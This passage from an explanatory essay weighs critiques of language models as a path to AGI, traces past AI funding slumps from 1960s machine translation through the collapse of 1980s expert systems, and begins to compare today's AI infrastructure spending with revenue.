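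Their solution is to have the model work out eight moves ahead whenever the votes are split, because a bad move often leads to an obvious contradiction a little later. With 13 counters on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini never finished the puzzle by voting alone, but finished 76 per cent of the time with this method. Different models tended to struggle with different moves, so combining several models might help too.

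Both systems were given the strategy and the division into steps. Much real work has no list of steps and no simulator, and the effects of a bad decision may take months to appear. Error correction has refuted the claim that compounding errors must make language models fail at long tasks, but it works best where someone can define a step and recognise a wrong one.

### Generalising beyond the training data

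Marcus thought that most of the weaknesses he listed came from a single cause, which he illustrated with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could repeat even numbers they hadn't seen before, but failed on every odd number, giving 14 (1110) for 15 (1111), for example. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never needed to produce a 1 in the last place and hadn't learned to.

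A person would have seen at once that the rule was to copy the number. Marcus concluded that neural networks can interpolate between their training examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. Twenty years later he still saw no general solution within deep learning, and he argued that AGI would need other techniques as well. His more recent evidence included a study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, in which adding an irrelevant sentence to the passages in a reading test reduced the average accuracy of 16 systems from 75 to 36 per cent.

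Later models did much better than he expected. In 2018 he listed questions that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer with deep learning, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. ChatGPT and its successors answer these easily, either because they have learned to extrapolate or because few questions still fall outside their training text.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Shojaee and colleagues point out that models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025, which suggests that the older questions had leaked into the training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-move River Crossing, perhaps because River Crossing puzzles of that size are rarer on the internet.

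Astra's success at private games and unpublished mathematics problems is harder to explain this way, even if it had practised on similar ones. Marcus's claim that networks cannot go beyond their training data now looks too strong, but it is still plausible that they become less reliable the further a task is from what they have practised. Today's agents also routinely write and run ordinary programs, which supports his recommendation to combine deep learning with other tools.

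### A model of the physical world

LeCun now mainly objects that language models learn from text, which leaves out most of what people know about the world. People rarely write down that a cup will fall if you let go of it, or how a shirt folds. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly the size of the text used to train a large language model. In September 2026 he told the French magazine Alliancy that language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

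The calculation proves less than it seems to, because most of those bytes are repetitive (one moment looks much like the next) and people who are blind from birth grow up just as intelligent without them. But the claim that models have a poor grasp of physics has some experimental support. IntPhys 2, a test published in 2025 by researchers at Meta, where LeCun then worked, includes videos of physically impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People nearly always spotted these events, while the video models of the time did little better than guessing.

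LeCun instead proposes a system that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next in a video, rather than every pixel. Meta trained one such system, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings of robots. It could then direct robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories to pick up and move new objects, with a success rate of 65 to 80 per cent. That is a good result from so little robot data, though still far from what a small child can do.

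Language models can now work with more than text. Mumuni and Mumuni describe vision-language-action models, which connect a language model to a robot's cameras and motors. If that approach succeeds, developers will be able to add the missing knowledge of the physical world.

A model needs to perform only non-physical tasks to count as Competent AGI, so it could qualify without being able to fold a shirt. LeCun could therefore be right about household robots even if he is wrong about most office work. But poor physical understanding would still be a handicap in desk work such as engineering design or planning a laboratory experiment.

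### Which gaps need a new method

Engineering has clearly been making models more reliable, through better training, checking and voting. Learning from the input has also improved a great deal under the existing method. Continual learning is the most likely to need a new method, because larger models have so far done little for it and notes are only a partial substitute. The inefficiency of training is the next most likely to need one. It is too early to tell whether physical understanding will, since developers have only recently begun training on video and robot data at scale.

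The critics also disagree about how much of the present method to keep. Karpathy treats language models as a foundation that needs further parts, which fits the claim that they are an early stage of AGI. Sutskever said after his interview that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing. Sutton and LeCun would rather start from a different kind of learning. LeCun and Sutskever each run a company that is pursuing an alternative, so they, like OpenAI, have a financial interest in being right.

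The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in March 2025, in its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. In it, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. People often cite this result to show that most researchers side with the critics, but the 475 respondents chose to take part and were not a random sample of AI researchers. About two thirds came from universities and just over half from North America, and people at the companies that build the largest models were probably under-represented. The respondents also answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

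The question's wording matters more than the sample. "Scaling up current AI approaches" could mean training larger models on more text, or it could include reinforcement learning, tools and stored notes, which were all in use by then. The question also didn't cover when AGI would arrive, or whether it would contain a language model or depend on one for its development. A researcher who expects AGI to come from adding a new kind of memory to a language model could have answered "very unlikely" and still believe ChatGPT was an early stage of AGI.

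## The setbacks of 1966 to 1980, and whether they were a winter

Sponsors have given up on AI research before because computers lacked some promised ability. Between 1966 and the late 1970s, machine translation, neural networks, British AI research and several American laboratories all lost support. Many histories now call part of this period the first AI winter. In each case researchers had met a real technical obstacle, but that was not always why they lost funding.

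### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in the sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". Hutchins (2004) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the program had only 250 word stems and endings, six rules, and at most two English equivalents for each entry. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle", and the program chose between them by checking which ending followed.

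The researchers showed more than 60 sentences, 49 of which the linguist Paul Garvin later published. The sentences included no negatives or questions, and the team had written many of the dictionary codes to suit them. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, nevertheless forecast that machines might translate important subjects in several languages within five years, or perhaps three. When Georgetown received a large grant in 1956, its researchers examined the 1954 method for a few months and then abandoned it.

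The main obstacle was that the right translation of a word can depend on facts that the text doesn't state. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) gives the example "The box was in the pen," where the box is a boy's toy box. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here, because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. No dictionary or rule of grammar contains that fact. Giving a computer all such facts would require a universal encyclopedia, which Bar-Hillel dismissed as a fantasy.

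He also explained why researchers overestimated their progress. A Russian sentence of 20 words might have tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program settles every word except four, and each of those has three possible meanings, only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 translations remain. The program seems to have done nearly all the work, but the last four words may be the ones that require knowledge of the world. Bar-Hillel was wrong to claim that no imaginable program could interpret "pen" correctly, since today's language models do so easily, but nobody in 1960 had a method that could.

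In October 1963 the agencies funding machine translation research asked for an independent review. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published it in 1966 as *Language and Machines*. The committee found no machine translation of general scientific text that was usable without a human editor. In one test, people read unedited machine translations of physics texts 21 per cent more slowly than human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. The cost of editing cancelled out the savings from using a machine. The US Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation and $33 for human translation under contract.

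The committee also said the government did not need machine translation. One official translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 of them in an average month. ALPAC counted $19.8 million of government spending on machine translation, more than the $16 million that Dreyfus had cited.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the true figure was nearer $12–13 million, because the total included computer equipment and loosely related research. He says the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years. Nelson (1967), in *Science* soon afterwards, found few American institutions still working on it. But some projects had ended before the committee reported. Georgetown's had received no funding since 1963, and Harvard's had finished in 1964.

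Hutchins agrees with the committee that the translations were poor, but criticises it for comparing translations by general-purpose systems with those of the 1954 sentences, which the developers had chosen because they would translate well. He also criticises it for considering only the American government's need for Russian documents. The committee still wanted some research on computers and language to continue. Its chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, which was more than the government had spent on machine translation in an average year.

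### Perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network that he developed with US Navy money in the late 1950s, came with even bigger promises. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence.

The trainable part of a basic perceptron is a single unit. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. Training changes the weights and the threshold until the outputs are right, and it always succeeds if suitable values exist.

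For some simple problems they don't. Exclusive-or (XOR), for example, should give 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The last column of the table shows the conditions that the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ would have to satisfy.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

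Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is zero or more, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *t*. The last row requires the opposite, so no choice of weights works.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and a third can output 1 when the first detector is on and the second is off. Researchers already knew this in the 1960s, but they lacked a good way to train such a network instead of setting its weights by hand.

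Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved much more than the XOR result. They studied networks in which many fixed detectors, each taking input from part of an image, feed one trainable unit. Such a network can't determine whether an image contains an odd or even number of black points unless at least one detector takes input from the whole image. XOR is the same problem for an image with only two points. If each detector takes input from only a small, fixed number of points, the network also can't always determine whether a shape is in one piece.

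Minsky and Papert did not prove that networks with several trainable layers had the same limits. They suspected that extending perceptrons in this way would be "sterile", but presented this as an intuition for further research to confirm or reject.

It turned out to be wrong. If a unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, it doesn't show whether a small change in a weight would help. Replacing the jump with a smooth curve lets an algorithm trace the error backwards through every layer and adjust each weight, which is how developers now train language models. Several people found versions of this method, called backpropagation, during the 1970s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. In 2012 a multilayer network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

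It is hard to say how much funding neural network research lost because of *Perceptrons*, since sponsors had already begun to favour programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. The field's loss of standing is clearer. Haigh says in *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk on AI as a brand, that the leading textbooks had removed all mention of neural networks by the early 1980s. Research continued, but often under other names, such as pattern recognition.

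### The Lighthill report

Respected scientists in Britain were still making such promises in 1972, when they told James Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill was an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI. The Science Research Council, which funded British university research, had asked him for an independent view of the field, and he spent two months on it.

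The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that recognised printed characters or worked out chemical structures. Category C used computer models to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, which Lighthill called "building robots", was meant to connect the other two by imitating human abilities in miniature worlds, such as a table of coloured blocks. He thought automation and brain modelling had made respectable though disappointing progress. He was much more negative about the robots, and because they were supposed to connect the other two categories, he doubted that AI was a single subject.

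Lighthill identified one general cause of the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. As a problem grows, the number of ways to combine its parts grows far faster. In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking *n* moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 35^*n* sequences. The table is calculated for a computer that examines a million sequences a second.

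| Moves ahead | Sequences | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years |

A chess program that checks every sequence of moves could look less than two moves further ahead in the same time on a computer a thousand times faster. Chess programs can safely skip many of these sequences, but the number that remains still grows exponentially as they look further ahead.

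Human knowledge helps much more. If a program has rules that pick out the six most plausible moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead means checking about 60 million sequences, which takes one minute. Lighthill accepted that such methods worked. He gave the example of DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data and succeeded because its developers had built in detailed knowledge of chemistry. But he considered this a setback for AI's larger ambitions, because people had supplied the intelligence and would have to do so again for every new subject. He was right about the labour involved, although companies would soon try to build businesses around such programs, known as expert systems.

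John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, points out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill lists many authors but no specific papers. He also debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill thought the robot research would have produced more applications by then if it were any good. McCarthy replied that people had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. He was astonished when Lighthill, an expert on fluids, said it was time to give up on turbulence too.

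The report may also have been less independent than it looked. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) finds that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong but leaves open how much it influenced him. Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* goes further, saying the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. If so, the report's argument about the combinatorial explosion served partly to justify a decision officials already wanted to make.

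Confidence in AI collapsed among British academics and funders and, according to an introduction to the online edition of Lighthill's report, stayed low for almost a decade. AI research continued, but the next attempt at a major national programme began only with a meeting in September 1982. The total loss in grants is uncertain.

### American defence money

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), later renamed DARPA, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* describes how ARPA funded well-connected groups without formal competition or requiring specific deliverables.

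Congress made this harder with the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but defence officials kept asking for military uses. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973 and traces it to Vietnam War-era worries that the military had too much power over universities. The restriction applied to every science the Pentagon supported, so it did not reflect a judgment about AI in particular.

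Speech understanding is the usual example of a project that DARPA cut because of its results. In 1971 the agency began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. In the popular account, DARPA wanted a system that pilots could talk to, felt that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had misled it, and in 1974 cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

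That account leaves out how the programme ended. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met the official targets, understanding about 95 per cent of test sentences with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It did so by accepting only sentences that followed a restricted grammar, which kept the number of possible word sequences small enough to search. A pilot would have had to learn which sentences were allowed. DARPA did not fund the follow-up programme that researchers had hoped for, because meeting the targets had not produced a system it could use.

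### Haigh's case that there was no first winter

Haigh's main evidence that AI kept growing outside the famous laboratories is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of computing's main professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter. Its membership grew by about 23 per cent a year over those last five years, while the whole ACM grew by less than 50 per cent in total between 1969 and 1978. By then one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

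Other signs also point to continued interest in AI during the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the decade. Its rise had paused only in the mid-1960s, a period usually remembered as a golden age. In 1979 American researchers founded a national AI association.

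Haigh thinks the winter story took hold partly because researchers at the elite laboratories gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. These researchers had been used to getting large contracts through informal agreements. For someone starting an AI course at an ordinary university, the 1970s may have looked like a period of growth.

The weakness of his argument is that membership measures interest in AI rather than research. A programmer in another field could join SIGART to receive its newsletter without doing any AI research. The group's bulletin described part of the AI community as a diffuse set of people elsewhere who thought AI might be relevant to them. Membership could therefore have tripled while the money for research fell. To rule that out, someone would need to add up grants from every agency, adjusted for inflation, and count the researchers they funded. Haigh presents his figures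 as only a first step. They also come from an American society, so they are little evidence about Britain.

Even so, they are enough to show that the 1970s weren't a winter for the whole field. A winter requires a lasting fall in interest as well as in money, and in the United States interest was rising quickly. Some parts of the field did have something like a winter. American machine translation lost most of its government money for two decades, and British AI went almost ten years without a major programme. These slumps had different causes and began at different times, so treating them as one event wrongly suggests that the whole field failed at once. Whether to count that combined event as a winter affects the later estimate of how often winters occur.

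### What a few public funders could do

*There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* gives three reasons why AI was vulnerable: a handful of laboratories did much of the work, the computers were expensive, and the field had little to sell that could attract other sponsors. So a single committee report or change in the law could do great damage, even if the law had nothing to do with AI.

Another source of money could revive a project. The University of Texas kept its machine translation project going until 1975, when it lost its funding, and restarted it in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. Siemens had a use for translation, so it could fund the work whatever the American government thought of the subject.

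Funders were often right about the state of the technology. Machine translation was poor in 1966, and the robots of 1972 could do very little. But funders were less reliable at predicting what would eventually work, as the recovery of neural networks shows. A sponsor can have good reason to stop funding a method that later succeeds, so a loss of funding today would be weak evidence that language models are a dead end.

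AI now has paying customers and mostly private investors, so a single government report could not cut off its funding in the same way. That removes one cause of past slumps, but the 1970s can't show how the field behaves when investors lose confidence, because the field had so few investors then. The collapse of the late 1980s, which ruined companies as well as research projects, is a closer comparison.

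## The expert-systems boom and the winter that followed

Companies first bought AI in large quantities in the 1980s. Most wanted expert systems, programs that reason from if-then rules. Developers wrote these rules after interviewing specialists. The market grew quickly but began to collapse in 1987, which left AI out of favour for most of the next two decades.

### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base is a list of rules, and the inference engine is a program that works out which rules apply to the case in hand. Suppose a computer maker uses three rules to check its customers' orders:

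1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a disk controller.
2. If the parts don't fit in one cabinet, add a second cabinet.
3. If the order includes a second cabinet, add a second power supply.

A customer orders a disk drive and other parts that exactly fill one cabinet. At first only rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller. The parts no longer fit, so the engine uses rule 2 to add a cabinet and then rule 3 to add a power supply. No more rules apply, so the engine stops. If someone asks why the order has a second power supply, the program can print the rules it used.

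This example works forwards from the facts, but other systems work backwards from a possible conclusion and look for facts that would support it. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built to diagnose blood infections, worked this way. The group later removed MYCIN's medical rules and kept the engine as a "shell", which others could fill with rules about another subject. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the group, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional.

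Three rules are enough to show what went wrong. Suppose the company launches a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 now adds a useless second controller, and rules 2 and 3 may add a cabinet and a power supply for it. Somebody has to add an exception to rule 1 and check every other rule that mentions controllers. That takes a minute with three rules, but nobody can remember how thousands of rules interact.

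The system can't learn from the mistake either. It will add the useless controller to every such order until a person notices and changes the rule.

Unusual orders cause a different problem. A customer who wants a disk drive as a spare part doesn't need a controller, and a clerk would probably ask whether to include one. The program adds one because none of its rules covers spare parts. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, note that such systems concentrated on a single task and often didn't specify the limits of their knowledge. A user might therefore get no warning that a case was outside those limits.

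Doug Lenat, a former Stanford researcher, tried to overcome this by giving a computer common sense. In 1983 he started Cyc, a project to write down roughly the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed as a fantasy. Lenat estimated that this would take 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but it never fulfilled that plan.

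### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The best-known expert system belonged to Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker. DEC's customers chose from a wide variety of parts, and some orders included incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. Technical editors had to check the orders, which created a bottleneck. In *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account, Polit says that many attempts to automate this checking had failed.

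John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a rule-based program, which he called R1 and DEC called XCON. In *R1*, McDermott (1981) explains that a typical computer system had about 90 components, and that the program knew enough at each step to recognise what to do next. It therefore needed little search and avoided the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described. But this required people to write down a great deal of detail about one company's products. The University of Auckland gives an approximate English version of one rule, which helps decide whether a particular disk can go into a cabinet.

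DEC began using R1/XCon regularly in January 1980. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. In Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh cites DEC's claim of more than $40 million, but that figure includes savings from a related system. DEC also sold computers to AI researchers, so it had a reason to advertise large savings.

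Keeping XCON up to date took much more work than DEC had expected. Most of the engineers who took it over knew little about AI, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. DEC later trained new maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

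XCON had about 750 rules when it arrived in 1980 and 2,500 by 1984. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it had reached 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 12 changes every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

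By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would be about $6 million, far less than either estimate of the savings, so XCON was probably a good investment. But DEC had thousands of similar orders to check each year, and mistakes in them were expensive. A company with a few hundred difficult decisions a year would need many of the same specialists and save much less.

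### Where the money came from

Histories of the period often say that companies were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI by 1985, much of it on their own AI departments. The figure is a rough estimate, and it is unclear what it includes. But large companies including Xerox, Hewlett-Packard and Exxon had AI groups by 1984.

Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and the Carnegie Group, four start-ups known as the "Gang of Four", led the market for expert-system software. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Software Gang Puts ‘Experts’ in the Office*, only IntelliCorp had avoided investment from big companies. Its president thought that a firm with General Motors as an investor might not do much business with Ford or Toyota.

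Other start-ups sold Lisp machines, computers designed to run the programming language that most American AI researchers used. In Lisp, lists of symbols can grow and shrink while a program runs. This flexibility used a lot of memory and slowed ordinary computers, partly because they had to check the type of data before each operation. Lisp machines did much of this checking in their circuits while performing the operation. They also stored programs more compactly. In *Symbolics, Inc*, Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues give the example of a short program that took up 576 bits on a standard research computer and 160 on an early Lisp machine.

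Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines, had 21 founders, most of them from MIT's AI laboratory. It launched its first machine in 1981 for about $70,000, and by the 1986 financial year its revenue had reached $114 million.

Governments joined in partly because they feared falling behind Japan. In the early 1980s the Japanese government, companies and universities began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build, by about 1992, computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum toured the United States warning that Japan would overtake American computing unless the government spent heavily on expert systems. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, points out that Feigenbaum had co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which stood to gain from that spending. She finds that the fears of Japanese superiority were unfounded.

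The American response was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983. DARPA promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. It assumed that existing AI methods were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the initiative's spending at over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Britain began its own programme, Alvey, and the European Community started ESPRIT.

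### The warning of 1984

The AAAI, then called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held its 1984 conference in Austin, Texas. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984) describes an exhibition hall where firms such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp demonstrated their products. A panel at the conference discussed whether the boom would end badly.

Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired it, described a worst case five years ahead in which DARPA's vehicles failed, the Japanese government abandoned computing, and companies and research funding also failed, as described earlier. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He didn't think this scenario, or even a milder version of it, was very likely, but he wanted researchers to restrain their claims and educate the public to prevent it.

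Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, so they staffed the groups with employees, some of whom had done little more than read a book on AI. He expected that these groups would disappoint their employers, and that company presidents would then complain to senior defence officials that they had spent millions on AI and got nothing for it.

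XCON's creator, John McDermott, disagreed. He thought customers who had expected too much would become better informed and be pleased with whatever help they got. An audience member then asked for successful expert systems other than XCON. McDermott named several but didn't know how much money they saved or how regularly people used them. This was weak evidence for an industry attracting so much investment.

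Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among the companies but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. One businessman in the audience said his company's four-person AI group was already trying to stop using the term "AI".

The transcript published by McDermott and colleagues doesn't list Marvin Minsky among the panellists at this meeting, though many accounts say he warned of a winter there. He appears only in an anecdote about a seminar in New York that the journalist Mitchell Waldrop had attended earlier that week. Minsky may have given a similar warning elsewhere.

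### The order of the collapse

The makers of Lisp machines got into trouble first. In January 1987 Symbolics laid off 160 people, 17 per cent of its staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Symbolics Lays Off 40 Workers in Chatsworth* attributed the layoffs to weak orders and reported that the company had been booming the year before. Tech Monitor traced the problem to software firms such as the Carnegie Group, which were rewriting their tools in C, a language that ran on many makes of computer. Customers could then run an expert system without buying a special machine.

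General-purpose workstations were also getting faster. Suppose a Lisp machine runs Lisp four times as fast as a workstation, and workstations double in speed every 18 months. If the Lisp machine doesn't improve, the workstation catches up in three years. Symbolics improved its designs, but manufacturers had sold only about 7,000 Lisp machines in total by 1988. Companies that sold general-purpose computers could spread the cost of designing a new chip over many more customers.

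Symbolics' revenue from training and consulting grew, but not enough to replace its lost sales of machines and other products.

| Financial year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

The fall had causes besides cheaper computers. Graylin and colleagues attribute part of it to lost demand from the American "Star Wars" missile-defence programme, for which DARPA had funded many expert systems. They also describe a badly run company whose managers disagreed about its purpose, and which insisted on designing everything itself, from chips to email software.

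A customer who replaced a Lisp machine with a cheaper workstation might still be using AI, so the hardware collapse alone wasn't a winter. But the Gang of Four software firms all lost money and cut staff in 1987 and 1988, even though cheaper computers should in principle have helped them. Teknowledge lost $6.7 million in one quarter on sales of $3.8 million, and Tech Monitor reported that the company was dismissing 60 of its 200 employees. Teknowledge blamed falling sales of expert-system tools, high development and marketing costs, and price competition.

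Phillips thinks the start-ups sold tools that customers lacked the expertise to use, when many wanted a finished answer to a business problem. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories and reached the market at about the same time. Companies such as Oracle made relational databases a standard part of corporate computing. But expert systems needed constant attention from specialists, who were scarce and expensive, and few companies could keep paying for it.

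Public funding for AI then declined too. DARPA's speech-recognition research had gone well, but its other AI projects had disappointed, and the government was cutting budgets. At the end of 1987 the agency abandoned its self-driving vehicle and shifted its computing money towards fast numerical machines. Japan's Fifth Generation project continued until 1992 but did not meet all its goals.

Haigh's claim that the winter arrived just as McDermott had described it is slightly exaggerated. The vehicle did fail when McDermott had said it might, but some start-ups survived and Japan did not leave computing. Schank was right that inexperienced corporate groups would struggle. However, Haigh attributes DARPA's retreat to poor results, budget cuts and new priorities, and does not mention complaints from company presidents.

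### The slump and the research that continued

Haigh calls what followed a two-decade slump. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the 1980s peak, and mentions of expert systems had fallen even faster. By his account, no one won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work in AI between 1995 and 2010.

Neither measure shows how much money researchers had, and Haigh warns that both may understate how well AI survived in universities. In 1991 the main American computing societies made AI one of ten subject areas that every computer science student should cover. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The slump still counts as a winter in the United States, because companies, the main public sponsor and the wider public all turned away from AI for years.

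Expert systems didn't disappear either. Many became ordinary business software under names such as "rule engines", which banks and insurers still use. People in the industry told Phillips that once a program succeeded, nobody called it AI any more.

Neural network research also continued, now often called machine learning. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. It had 9,760 adjustable numbers, learned from about 7,300 digits and misread 5 per cent of new ones. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, the kind of general-purpose computer that was replacing Lisp machines. By the late 1990s, banks were using its successors to read more than a tenth of American cheques.

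DARPA's abandoned vehicle programme had also supported research at Carnegie Mellon, where Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a van by imitating a human driver. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, a network design that could retain information over long sequences. Google later used it for speech recognition and translation.

Language research moved away from handwritten rules. Researchers at IBM estimated the probability of each word from the words before it by counting how often those sequences occurred in large collections of text. They used this method first for speech recognition and later for translation. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues replaced the counts with a neural network that learned to predict the next word. Today's language models descend directly from this work.

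These researchers had useful methods long before they had enough data and computing power. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest had about 60 million adjustable numbers, roughly 6,000 times as many as LeCun's postcode reader. It learned from 1.2 million photographs on two graphics cards made for video games. Nobody in 1992 could have bought that much computing power for the price of two graphics cards, so the winter probably delayed deep learning by much less time than the winter lasted. More money might still have kept more people working on neural networks and produced better methods sooner.

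### Conditions to check today

Disappointing results alone did not cause the winter of the late 1980s. Four conditions occurred within about five years of one another, and each suggests a question that anyone can ask about AI now:

- Have AI developers missed the specific promises on which they raised money? DARPA had promised a self-driving vehicle and the Fifth Generation project had promised computers that could converse.
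- Have paying customers stopped buying or renewing? Many companies tried expert systems in the 1980s, but few kept paying for the staff to maintain them.
- Can customers get the same work done with something much cheaper? Ordinary workstations ruined the makers of Lisp machines, even for customers who still wanted AI.
- Are public funders withdrawing at about the same time? DARPA redirected its money in 1987 and Japan's project ended in 1992. Today the largest private backers belong in this check too.

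## Testing whether revenue can support the investment

AI companies today have far more paying customers than the makers of expert systems had, but they have also promised to spend far more, so even rapid growth in sales may not cover the cost. We can test this by comparing what the industry spends with what its customers pay, though that comparison is easy to get wrong.

### How to compare spending with income

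Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

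Comparing a year's capex directly with a year's AI revenue is misleading, because chips and buildings earn money for several years. Tunguz (2026) calculates that the big cloud companies are spending twelve dollars on new capacity for every dollar they earn from AI. That shows how big the bet is, but not whether it will pay. A fairer comparison takes five steps:

1. Take one year's capex and leave out anything unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.
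2. Divide it by the equipment's useful life, the number of years for which it is worth running. The result is the yearly depreciation.
3. Add running costs, such as electricity, repairs, staff and interest.
4. Add the profit that the owner of the data centre and the AI company each need.
5. Compare the total with what end customers pay, meaning people and businesses outside the AI industry.

Annual depreciation depends heavily on the equipment's useful life. Capex of $730 billion comes to about $122 billion a year over six years, or $243 billion a year over three. Those figures cover only one year's purchases. If companies spend the same amount every year and the equipment lasts six years, yearly depreciation eventually equals yearly spending.

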